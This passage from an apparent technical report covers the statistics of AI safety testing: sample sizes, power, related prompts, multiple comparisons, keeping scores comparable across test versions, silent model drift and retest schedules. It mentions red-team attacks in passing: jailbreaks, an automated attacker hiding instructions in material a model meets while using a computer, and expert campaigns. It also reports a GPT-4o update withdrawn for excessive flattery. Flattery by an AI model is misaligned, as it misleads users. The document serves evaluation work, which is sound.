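The sample sizes assume that the acceptable alternative is a halved rate, which Kaur chose because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If the alternative is a model that almost never fails, cutting the odds of a 1% failure rate tenfold takes 230 prompts instead of 458. If the acceptable rate is 0.9%, it takes about 2,280. The relative strength of a clean result and a failure as evidence also changes, because a single failure is very strong evidence against the claim that a model almost never fails. A tester should therefore choose both rates based on what users could tolerate, and publish them.

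Requiring a clean result can reject acceptable models, which the table doesn't show. A model with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% passes all 458 prompts only about 10% of the time. It would average more than two failures, and each failure roughly doubles the odds of unacceptable risk, so a test with two failures cuts those odds by a factor of 2.5 instead of ten. A tester who wants acceptable models to pass reliably needs a larger test that allows some failures.

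The 1% rate that Kaur assumes for leading models is an estimate, and Kaur acknowledges that published figures are sparse. Recent results suggest that 1% is reasonable for the best models but too low for many others. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report that on 1,849 prompts from Scale AI, the two best models had violation rates under 1%, every closed frontier model was under 16%, and the leading open-weight model reached 44%. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeed 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. Tests of a few hundred prompts can give useful measurements of rates of several percent. But the tolerable rate doesn't depend on a model's actual rate, and for weapons a tester may need to rule out rates far below 1%.

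The limit of 100,000 prompts is also an assumption, and new methods may avoid it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collect answers from a version of a model deliberately made less safe, so that harmful answers are more common. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model gives an answer 100 times as often, that answer counts as one-hundredth of a failure. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. This method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000.

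This weakens the claim that rare failures cannot be measured, but mainly for developers, who can alter their models and calculate the probabilities. The method also estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt, while a category's rate depends on many prompts. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change a prompt's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. They use the estimates to predict failures on unseen prompts, but those predictions still depend on a varied initial set of prompts.

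Kaur points out that skilled red teaming offers another way past the limit. Suppose a team's full campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds of unacceptable risk by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 prompts without a failure do when the unacceptable rate is 0.1%. If the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. These percentages are illustrative, and a team would have to measure its own, partly by attacking a model known to be unsafe. The team must also count the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, because messages adapted to the model's previous replies are not independent tests.

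Kaur, the paper's only author, works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. This affiliation matters little for the arithmetic, which extends a 1983 result and can be checked by anyone. It matters more for the recommendation that developers use independent evaluators, because security companies may sell that service. The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the prompts are independent.

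### Comparing two models

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on a set of evaluations. Supporting that claim takes many more prompts than bounding one model's failure rate, because chance affects both models' scores.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, the number of prompts per model is approximately

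n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, or 4,670 in a two-sided test. Kaur estimates that a 520-prompt benchmark would detect this halving only 22.6% of the time. A developer who wanted 80% power in each of 16 categories would need nearly 59,000 prompts per model.

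Smaller differences take far more prompts to detect. Confirming the gap of 0.01 points between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on claude.ai would take about 5.7 million prompts per model, even if the published rates were exactly right.

These figures assume that the two models' results are independent. When both models answer the same prompts, they tend to fail on some of the same ones, and the tester can remove the effect of that shared difficulty by comparing the models prompt by prompt. Miller (2024) recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and calls the gain in precision "free". If the correlation between the two models' failures is 0.5, detecting the halving takes about 1,940 shared prompts instead of 3,679. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes a power calculation that accounts for this correlation. The developer has to keep the result for every prompt, because the comparison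 can't be made from two published percentages.

### Prompts that fail together

Testers often produce prompts by rewording a smaller number of originals. A model that refuses one version of a request for a fake invoice will probably refuse the next, so the extra version adds less information than a new request would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If 520 prompts form 52 families of ten and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size drops to about 95.

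The loss can be large in practice. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages. A safety suite that repeats its prompts in several languages has the same problem.

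If a test finds no failures, the tester can't estimate ρ from it, because every family has the same perfect score. Miller's adjusted standard error is then zero, like the unadjusted one. Bowyer and colleagues found that it also performs poorly in small samples that do contain failures. The tester has to take ρ from earlier tests or try several values. For 520 prompts in 52 families with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57% if ρ is 0, and 5.6% if every family behaves as a single prompt. If ρ is 0.1, a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families, gives a bound of about 0.8%. The shortcut of putting the effective sample size of 274 into the exact formula gives 1.1%, so it is only a rough guide.

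### Counting prompts or answers

Several answers to the same prompt also form a family, and a tester who mixes up prompts and answers can publish a rate that readers can't interpret. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported four cases, on 328 prompts, in which the model's response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counted by prompt, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

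But the testers had collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card didn't include the number of harmful answers. If a single harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could have produced between 4 and 20 harmful answers, a rate per answer of 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive answers, so the rate per answer matters more for predicting what they will see. Dividing the four prompts by 1,640 answers would mix the two units and could understate the rate fivefold.

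Even with the missing count, a tester couldn't treat the 1,640 answers as independent. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of its answers to one flagged prompt, while on most prompts it apparently never did. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each prompt, then calculating the standard error from those averages. Extra answers make each prompt's average more precise, but only new prompts reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

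The share of prompts that draw at least one harmful answer also rises with the number of answers sampled per prompt. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when each was asked 10,000 times. Claude 2's result of four in 328 came from a test that used five answers per prompt, so it is comparable only with results from tests that used the same number.

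### Sixteen comparisons at once

Suppose a developer compares a new model with the old one in 16 categories and flags every category where the new model is worse at the 5% significance level. Even if nothing has changed, each category has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. Splitting each category into seven languages makes 112 comparisons, and the developer should then expect five or six false alarms on average.

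The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each category is tested at the 0.31% level. This makes real regressions easier to miss. The table shows what happens if the failure rate in one category doubles from 0.5% to 1%.

| Method | Prompts per category, per model | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of catching the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
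| 5% threshold | 3,679 | 56% | 80% |
| 0.31% threshold | 3,679 | 5% | 40% |
| 0.31% threshold, larger test | about 7,600 | 5% | 80% |
| 5% threshold, then a fresh test of flagged categories | 3,679, and as many again if flagged | 4% | 64% |

With the same number of prompts, the correction raises the chance of missing the regression from 20% to 60%. Holm's method is slightly less strict, comparing the smallest p-value with 5%/16, the next with 5%/15, and so on, and stopping at the first that misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories, so it detects more regressions when several categories have worsened. *evalci* applies either method to every comparison the user runs, including those within subsets, so a developer cannot correct only for the comparisons it chooses to publish.

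For an internal safety check, the last method in the table is usually the best trade-off. When nothing has changed, it flags fewer than one category per release on average, so the second round of testing takes little work. A developer for whom a missed regression is much worse than a false alarm could investigate every flagged category without waiting for the second result. A public claim that a model has improved in one category needs the stricter standard, since the developer could otherwise pick whichever of the 16 categories happened to look best.

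The 56% figure assumes that chance affects each category separately, which is reasonable if the categories have different prompts, but real changes are less likely to be separate. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors, including how strictly a model refuses, explain most of the differences between models. Training that makes a model slightly less strict could therefore slightly raise its failure rate in many categories at once. If the rate rose from 0.5% to 0.6% in every category, a test with 3,679 prompts would detect the rise in any given category 14% of the time, but a single test on all 16 categories together would detect it about 75% of the time.

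## Keeping results comparable across test versions and retests

A significance test can show that a model's failure rate has risen since the last release, but not whether the model got worse or the test got harder. Developers revise their test suites with almost every release, and they keep changing the products they test, sometimes without changing the name. Anyone comparing a pass rate from February with one from September has to find out what else changed in between.

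### What can change between two dates

The examples in this table come from system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026.

| What changed | Test or system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Test | Hindi versions of every prompt |
| Categories | Test | A new category for illegal substances |
| Attack tools | Test | A stronger automated attacker |
| Judge | Test | New graders for conversations about self-harm |
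| Usage policy | Test, and often the system too | Two child safety tests merged to match a revised policy |
| System prompt | System, if users get it too | New instructions on claude.ai about self-harm |
| Safeguards | System | Filters that block fewer harmless requests |
| Model behind an unchanged name | System | Later versions of models OpenAI had already released |

A new usage policy changes which answers the judge should fail. If the developer also trains the model to follow the new policy, the system changes too, and the two effects on the pass rate are hard to separate. A system prompt that starts every user's conversation is part of the system, but one the tester wrote for a particular test is part of that test. Safeguards count as part of the system only if the written definition of the pass rate includes them.

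A retest is meant to detect changes in the system. If the test has changed too, a difference in results could come from either change, so the tester has to avoid changing the test or measure how the changes affect the results.

### How developers explain shifting scores

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results for older models next to those of a new one, so readers can compare models within one system card. An older model's score may not match the one first published, and the two companies give different reasons for this. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards. One reason it gives for mismatches is that the comparison figures in its GPT-6 Astra card come from the latest versions of earlier models, which may have changed since launch. Those figures help someone choosing a model today, but they don't show how the earlier models behaved when they came out.

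In notes under its tables, Anthropic attributes differences from earlier system cards to "routine evaluation updates", usually without listing the updates. Readers can tell that old and new scores may not be comparable, but not which test was stricter or by how much.

Anthropic is more specific about one cybersecurity test in its Fable 5.1 card, in which an automated attacker tries to get a model with safeguards to carry out tasks such as a ransomware attack. Anthropic improved the test's isolated environment and its checks on the records of each run, removed two tasks that no longer worked in that environment, and added seven. It also upgraded the model that looks for runs in which the attacker cheated, and settled on eight runs per model. It then reran the test on Fable 5.1 and three older models. Readers can compare these four results and know why the older models' scores may have changed,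 but they can't tell how much each change contributed because Anthropic made them all at once.

### One model, two sets of results

Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of how much a revised test can change a published rate. Anthropic first reported the model's results in February 2026, then published new ones in April in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test | February | April | Main changes to the test |
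|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful single messages | 99.64% | 99.27% | New, split and merged categories |
| Harder single messages | 99.18% | 99.19% | 1,000 prompts per category instead of 5,000 |
| Self-harm, single messages | 99.75% | 99.41% | Prompts on disordered eating moved to their own category |
| Self-harm, conversations | 82% | 64% | New graders |
| Malicious coding requests | 99.59% | 83.31% | 12 harder cases added, one safeguard left out |

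The harder single-message test changed only in size, and its result moved by 0.01 points. The other tests' results fell by between a third of a point and 18 points.

The new category of illegal substances had a larger effect on Mythos Preview, which passed 97.84% of the harmful single messages, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the prompts about illegal substances, while Opus 4.6 failed less than 5%. If the test's 16 categories count equally, a 25% failure rate in one of them lowers the overall pass rate by about 1.6 points. Mythos Preview failed 2.16% of the prompts overall, so its failure rate in the other 15 categories can't have been much above 0.6%, which is about the same as Opus 4.6's. The two models also scored about the same on the harder test, 99.14% and 99.19%, and that test has no prompts about illegal substances. Without the new category,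 Anthropic would have reported nearly equal scores and missed a real weakness in Mythos Preview.

The 16-point fall on malicious coding requests comes mostly from the 12 added cases. The February test had 49 malicious prompts. If Opus 4.6 still passed 99.59% of those in April, it must have passed only about 17% of the new ones to score 83.31% on all 61. Anthropic says that earlier models often failed to refuse new tasks about creating ransomware, which is consistent with this estimate. Mythos Preview scored 96.72%, so it must have passed at least 83% of the new cases even if it passed every old one.

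The dropped safeguard was a reminder to consider whether a file is malicious. Anthropic found that it no longer made Opus 4.6 safer, so leaving it out probably explains little of the fall. The February card also contains a score of 83.20% for Opus 4.6 with no safeguards. A reader who compared that figure with April's 83.31% would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

For conversations about self-harm, Anthropic replaced one grader with two, partly to catch replies that refer the user to a crisis line too late or validate a reluctance to seek help. The published margins of error imply about 50 conversations per model, so the number of acceptable conversations for Opus 4.6 fell from about 41 to 32. Chance alone could just barely produce a drop that large between two new sets of 50, so the stricter graders may not account for all of it.

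### Separating a change of test from a change of model

To separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the suite, the tester needs to run the old model on the new suite. Suppose the old model passed 97% of the old suite and passes 93% of the new one, while the new model passes 94% of the new one. The new model scores one point higher on the same suite, but a reader who saw only the 97% and 94% figures would conclude that safety had fallen by three points.

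| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 97% | 93% |
| New model | not tested | 94% |

The top row shows the same model on two suites, so the change of test lowered the score by four points. The right-hand column shows two models on the same suite, and the new model scores one point higher. Together, these two differences produce the apparent fall of three points.

With 1,000 prompts in the new suite, the margin of error on the one-point gain would be about ±2.2 points if the two models' results were independent. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would make it smaller.

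The three results also don't determine what the new model would have scored on the old suite. Adding the one-point gain to the old model's 97% gives 98%. But on the new suite, the new model fails six-sevenths as often as the old one (6% against 7%), and applying that ratio to the old model's 3% failure rate on the old suite gives a pass rate of 97.4%. A tester should therefore describe the gain as one point *on the new suite*, rather than convert old scores to a new scale.

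The choice between points and ratios makes a large difference when the new test is much harder. For its February card, Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan to hide instructions in material that the model meets while operating a computer. The original attacker no longer succeeded at all against Opus 4.5 with its reasoning mode on, so Gray Swan supplied a stronger one. Anthropic reported results for both attackers. These are the shares of single attempts that succeeded with reasoning off:

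| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 0.71% | 0.29% |
| Stronger attacker | 35.4% | 20.0% |

The improvement was 0.42 percentage points against one attacker and 15.4 against the other. The two results are more consistent when measured by the attacker's odds of success (successes divided by failures), which fell by 59% and 54%.

Even this agreement disappears when the attacker gets 200 attempts. The original attacker succeeded at least once in 28.6% of scenarios against Opus 4.5 and 7.14% against Opus 4.6, while the stronger attacker reached 85.7% against both. These percentages are consistent with a test of 14 scenarios, in which the original attacker succeeded in four and one, and the stronger attacker in 12 for each model. Opus 4.6 is harder to attack on a single attempt, but a strong attacker with enough attempts succeeds against either model in most scenarios.

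### Linking across several releases

Few system cards include the model from several releases ago, but a reader can sometimes link two distant cards through the models between them. Opus 4.6 passed 99.64% of Anthropic's harmful single messages in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 94.67% in September, so failures seem to have become about 15 times as common. A reader can link these two results through the April card and Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5.

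| Period | Same model, revised test | Same card, different model |
|---|---|---|
| February to April | Opus 4.6: 99.64% to 99.27% (−0.37) | Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6: 99.27% to 98.53% (−0.74) |
| April to June | Sonnet 4.6: 98.53% to 97.71% (−0.82) | Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5: 97.71% to 96.94% (−0.77) |
| June to September | Fable 5: 96.94% both times (0) | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1: 96.94% to 94.67% (−2.27) |
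| Total | −1.19 | −3.78 |

By this estimate, changes to the test account for about a quarter of the five-point fall, and differences between the models explain the rest. But the February suite had no category for illegal substances, where most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and its immediate predecessor, Opus 5, arises. On the February suite, the newer models might have scored almost as well as Opus 4.6. The estimate of −3.78 points therefore applies to tests that include the new category, and doesn't mean that the models became worse at everything the February suite measured.

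Linking also assumes that a revision affects different models about equally, which clearly fails in one case in the cards. In April, Mythos Preview behaved appropriately in 94% of conversations about self-harm, and Sonnet 4.6 in 76%. In June, Mythos Preview scored 70% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 74%. A tester who used Sonnet 4.6 as the link would estimate that the test had become two points harder and attribute the other 22 points of Mythos Preview's drop to the model itself.

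Anthropic's general explanation is again routine updates, and the revised test may penalise a habit that Mythos Preview has and Sonnet 4.6 lacks. Chance may also have contributed, since each of Mythos Preview's rates seems to be based on about 50 conversations. The model itself could have changed, though Anthropic doesn't mention this. When two old models' rates change this differently between test versions, no single adjustment can make the results comparable, and the tester should start a new series.

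Changes in reporting rules can also shift results. Mythos Preview's result on harmful single messages fell from 97.84% in April to 95.86% in June. The April figure averages runs with reasoning on and off, while the June figure uses only runs with reasoning on. April's result with reasoning on was 97.35%, so the fall on the same basis is about 1.5 points instead of about two.

### Anchor prompts and stored answers

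Rerunning the old model may be impossible. When Anthropic revised its surveillance test for the Sonnet 5 card, it had already withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a US export control directive, so it printed "n/a" in place of their results. Testers can prepare for this by keeping an anchor set, a group of prompts that stays the same across versions of the suite.

In the earlier example, suppose the new suite has 1,000 prompts, of which 600 are anchors from the old suite and 400 are new.

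| | 600 anchors | 400 new prompts | Whole new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 97% | 87% | 93% |
| New model | 98% | 88% | 94% |

The tester already has the old model's result on the anchors, so they can find the one-point gain without running that model again. Both models score ten or more points lower on the new prompts than on the anchors, which explains why the total fell. With 600 anchors, however, the margin of error on a one-point gain is about ±1.8 points, and with 200 it would be around ±3. With a small anchor set, the tester can detect a large change in a model but not a typical improvement between releases.

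The anchor prompts should cover every harm category. If a tester keeps the fraud prompts but replaces the weapons prompts, the anchors can't show whether the model has become worse on weapons. The tester also has to use the same judge, settings and number of tries on the anchors each time. The anchors should include more than the easiest prompts, because two models that pass all of those can still differ on the rest of the test.

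If only the judge changes, the tester can rescore stored answers with the new judge. If the old judge passes 97% of the old model's answers and the new judge passes 95% of the same answers, the new judge is two percentage points stricter on that model. Judges often make different errors on different systems, so the tester should also score the new model's answers with both judges. If the old judge's scores show an improvement and the new judge's don't, people need to read the answers on which the two judges disagree.

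Rescoring stored answers takes little work and avoids the random variation from generating new ones. If Anthropic had scored the February conversations about self-harm with both the old and new graders, it could have reported how much of the 18-point fall came from the graders. Rescoring is not enough when an attacker uses the judge's verdicts to choose the next attempt. The tester then has to repeat the attack, because a different judge would have led the attacker to try different things.

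To compare results later, the tester has to save each prompt and the complete answer, including any actions the model took. The tester also has to save the judge's instructions and record its exact version. If the judge is a hosted model, its provider may withdraw it, making the old verdicts impossible to reproduce. Using an open-weight judge and storing a copy avoids this problem.

### Version numbers and change logs

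Every published pass rate should name the version of the test suite used. One sensible convention from software is to raise the main number (from 2 to 3) when scores are no longer comparable, and the second number (from 2.1 to 2.2) for corrections that barely affect scores. A change log then lists the date of each revision and the old models' results before and after it. "Routine updates" would be a poor entry because readers couldn't use it to adjust for the change.

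Corrections belong in the log too. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 22 it revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, to correct a misconfiguration. The same day it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Two people who quote the card accurately could therefore give different figures, so a reference to a system card should include the date the writer read it.

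Anthropic made a different kind of error in a December 2025 blog post, which reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% on a test of whether a model can recover when a conversation about self-harm has gone badly. Two months later, Anthropic corrected the post with a footnote explaining that the figure came from an earlier version of the model. In July 2026, it reported the results of some attacks on an earlier version of Claude Opus 5, but this time it said so and explained why it expected the released model to behave the same way. That reason may be right, but readers can judge it only because Anthropic stated which version it had tested.

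The log should also distinguish remeasured results from those copied from an earlier report. Fable 5's rate on harmful single messages through the API is 96.94% (±0.21 points) in the June, July and September cards. A rerun would almost certainly have changed the second decimal at least once, so Anthropic probably carried the figure over. That is reasonable if the test and the model stayed the same, but it would give a false impression of stability if either had changed.

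The best time to link two test versions is while the old one is still in use. Anthropic ran its new adversarial election test internally for a couple of releases before publishing its results. A tester who runs both suites side by side like this can publish results for older models when the new series begins.

### Why an old suite loses value

A suite that never changes gradually stops measuring anything useful, even though keeping it fixed would avoid all these difficulties. One reason is saturation, where current systems score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI dropped two tests of hidden instructions for this reason, and GPT-6 Astra scores 99.99% on a related test that OpenAI kept. It had already introduced its main safety test because an earlier one was relatively saturated.

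A saturated test can still reveal a large step backwards. Anthropic described its single-message tests as nearly saturated in February 2026, but kept them to identify "clear regressions". If a model's pass rate on such a test falls from 99.6% to 97%, something has gone wrong. But the test can't show whether users would notice any improvement between a model at 99.6% and one at 99.7%.

Making a test suite harder is difficult. For the February card, Anthropic generated 5,000 new harmful prompts in each of 14 policy areas and reworded them to hide the user's intent, hoping to reveal differences between its models. Opus 4.6 still passed 99.18% and Opus 4.5 passed 99.28%. The suite was so large that this 0.1-point gap was statistically significant, but Anthropic's reviewers found no meaningful difference in safety when they read the answers.

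The same effort worked much better on harmless prompts, to which Anthropic added long justifications and academic framing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.09% of the original harmless prompts but 8.50% of the revised ones, because it treated the elaborate explanations as a sign of deception. Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04%. Two months later, the new category of illegal substances separated models on harmful prompts by more than 20 points, so looking for subjects the suite had left out was more productive than disguising those it already covered.

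Training is the other reason test suites become less informative over time. Prompts may leak onto the internet and end up in a model's training data. More often, the developer uses the suite to find faults and then trains the model to fix them. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed the model was refusing too many harmless prompts, traced the problem to prompts with images, and reduced it through further training. The fix benefits users, but the final over-refusal rate partly reflects how well Anthropic fixed the faults this suite revealed, so it may understate how often the model refuses other harmless requests.

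A tester can check for this by comparing results on the anchors with results on new prompts of the same kind and difficulty. If a new model improves by three points on the anchors and not at all on the new prompts, it has probably learned the anchors. OpenAI had half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by an attacking model whose output it had never used for training. If a model improved only on the other half, that would suggest it had learned to resist one attacker's habits.

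Anchor prompts are especially exposed because they stay in use longest. It helps to keep them private and to replace a fraction, such as a fifth, in each version. Consecutive versions then share most of their anchors, but versions five steps apart may share none.

### Drift behind an unchanged name

A developer can change a model it hosts online without asking anyone. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a known jailbreak added, its rate fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-3.5's rate on the plain questions rose from 2% to 8%. By June, a pass rate measured in March on the plain questions would have been too low for GPT-4 and too high for GPT-3.5.

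These models are long obsolete, but developers still change models without renaming them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that its tests before release had looked good, but that none of them had specifically tracked flattery. Repeating those tests more often would not have revealed the problem.

A filter can also pass requests to another model, as in Gray Swan's coding test of Fable 5.1. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics, which it estimated would happen in less than 5% of sessions on average. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that many users believed in July that Fable 5 had become less capable. paddo says an outside tester showed within a day that the model was the same and that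 a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The pseudonymous post is weak evidence for what users experienced, but the switching is well documented.

Testers dealt with the switching in incompatible ways. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included the substitute's answers, so its scores mixed the results of two models. Vals AI published one set of scores with those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the system switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of tasks and recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the response, so a tester who saved only the responses would have attributed both models' work to one.

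Anthropic's tables contain a probable example of drift in a pass rate. Fable 5's pass rate on harmful single messages on claude.ai rose from 98.51% in July to 99.54% in September, so its failure rate fell by more than two-thirds. Over the same period, its over-refusal rate on claude.ai rose from 0.49% to 0.59%, while its API results didn't change. A more cautious system prompt on claude.ai would explain both changes. The cards don't confirm this, and Anthropic's usual note about updated evaluations also applies. But a change in the test would probably have changed the claude.ai results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 too, and those stayed the same.

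Where a provider offers dated versions of a model, a company can partly protect itself from changes by staying on one version until the provider withdraws it. This keeps the model's weights fixed, but the provider may still change the filters around the model. A tester should therefore record the version requested and, for every answer, the model that wrote it.

### How often to retest

A company can retest on a schedule, after a known change, or both. Retesting after a change is more efficient because the tester checks when the system's behavior is likely to have changed. The company running the chatbot tested for fraud knows when it edits the system prompt, and it can run the suite before users see the new version. But it may not know when its supplier adjusts a filter, and scheduled tests are meant to catch such unannounced changes.

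Suppose a change for the worse happens at a random moment, the company tests at intervals of T, and each test detects the change with probability s. The first test after the change comes T/2 later on average. If each test has an independent chance of success, it takes 1/s tests on average to detect the change, and each one after the first adds another T. The mean delay is therefore

T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

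With a test every three months and a 40% chance of detection each time, the mean delay is 3 × (2.5 − 0.5) = 6 months. If that chance were 80%, the mean delay would be 2.25 months. Even a perfect test leaves a mean delay of six weeks, because a change can't be detected until the next test.

The formula is too optimistic if the suite has no prompts that the change affects. Then s is close to zero, and the company could test every day without finding anything, as with GPT-4o's flattery. The formula is also too optimistic about slow changes if the company compares each result only with the previous one. A failure rate that rises by 0.2 points each quarter may never set off an alarm, even though it rises by 0.8 points in a year. The company should also compare each retest with a fixed baseline.

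### False alarms from frequent tests

Testing more often shortens the wait for the next test but creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a company can run about 14,700 prompts per category each year and wants to detect a failure rate that doubles from 0.5% to 1%. It could run 3,679 prompts every quarter or a third as many every month. The quarterly test would detect the doubling 80% of the time if the baseline test were the same size.

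| Schedule | Threshold per test | Chance of detection per test | Mean delay | False alarms a year in 16 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 3,679 prompts | 5% | 80% | 2.3 months | 3.2 |
| Monthly, 1,226 prompts | 5% | 42% | 1.9 months | 9.6 |
| Monthly, 1,226 prompts | 1.7% | 24% | 3.6 months | 3.2 |

The monthly tests find the problem about two weeks sooner, but they produce three times as many false alarms. If the company uses a stricter threshold to reduce the false alarms to the quarterly level, the monthly tests become slower than the quarterly ones. A few large tests are better than many small ones for detecting a modest change in a rare failure. But even 50 prompts a day would be enough to detect a sudden collapse, such as a filter being accidentally switched off, and a large quarterly test would detect it much too late.

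A company can run a small fixed set of prompts daily and the full suite each quarter and after any known change. When results from the small set suggest a change, the company repeats the test with fresh prompts before acting, as it would for a flagged category. It can also combine several months of results, which makes a persistent change easier to see than in any one small test.

The schedule should account for how quickly models are replaced. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its successor ten weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company that always used the newest version and tested it in late August and late November would have had no result for Fable 5.1.

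Retests should also include past failures. OpenAI runs regression tests to make sure that jailbreaks found in earlier rounds no longer work on GPT-6 Astra. Each of these prompts once succeeded, and the developer has since tried to fix the weakness, so even a single failure is worth investigating, however good the overall pass rate is. The results belong in a separate table. If a tester added 200 of these prompts to a suite of 1,000, a model that passed all 200 and 94% of the original suite would appear to improve from 94% to 95%. The developer may also have trained on the exact wording, so the tester should add new variants of each request to see whether the fix works more generally.

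### What laws and company frameworks require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, ties retesting to both dates and events. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define, for instance after a certain time or amount of training. They also agree to update their report to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Further training or access to new tools could be such a reason. For their most capable models, developers agree to update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

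California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, and to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The act doesn't set an interval for repeating a test on an unchanged model.

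Both sets of rules concern the most severe harms, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the same focus and commits the company to regularly evaluating its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer could comply with all three without rerunning its tests on fraud or self-harm between releases. A business that depends on pass rates in those categories has to agree a retest schedule with its supplier or run the tests itself.

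## What the rate says about behaviour after release

A company can repeat a test to check whether its chatbot still handles the same prompts as well as before. To estimate how often the chatbot will do harm once customers use it, the company also needs to know how the test prompts relate to what customers type. If the chatbot passes all 520 prompts in a suite, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.57%, but the result sets no limit on its failure rate for other kinds.

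Kaur gives an extreme case in which one kind of request makes up nearly all of real use and almost none of the test. A model could fail on every such request and still pass the test, however many prompts the test has. To infer a limit on failures in use from a test result, the tester has to add an assumption that links the two.

### What the linking assumption has to supply

A system's failure rate in use is a weighted average over the kinds of request it receives:

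failure rate in use = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each w is the share of real requests of one kind, and each r is the failure rate on that kind. A test can estimate r for the kinds it covers if its prompts resemble the real ones, but w has to come from usage data.

Suppose a suite covers kinds of request that make up a share c of real use, and the test puts an upper bound u on the failure rate for those kinds. The system might fail on everything else, so the tester can conclude only that the failure rate in use is at most

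cu + (1 − c)

With u at 0.57% and c at 99%, the limit is 1.56%, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the 1% of requests that the suite doesn't cover. If c is 90%, the limit is 10.5%. Adding more prompts of the same kinds lowers u but doesn't change c. The limit assumes that the system fails on every request outside the suite. Few systems would, but a tester who claims a lower limit is making some other assumption about those requests and should state it.

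Readers who ignore the mix of requests can overestimate or underestimate the problem. Suppose a chatbot fails 15% of fraud prompts and handles 10 million conversations a month, of which one in 1,000 asks for help with a fraud. It would help with about 1,500 frauds a month, or 0.015% of its conversations, so a reader who applied the 15% to all conversations would overstate the problem a thousandfold. But even a very low failure rate can mean many failures. A system that receives 10 million requests of the relevant kind and fails on 0.1% of them fails 10,000 times.

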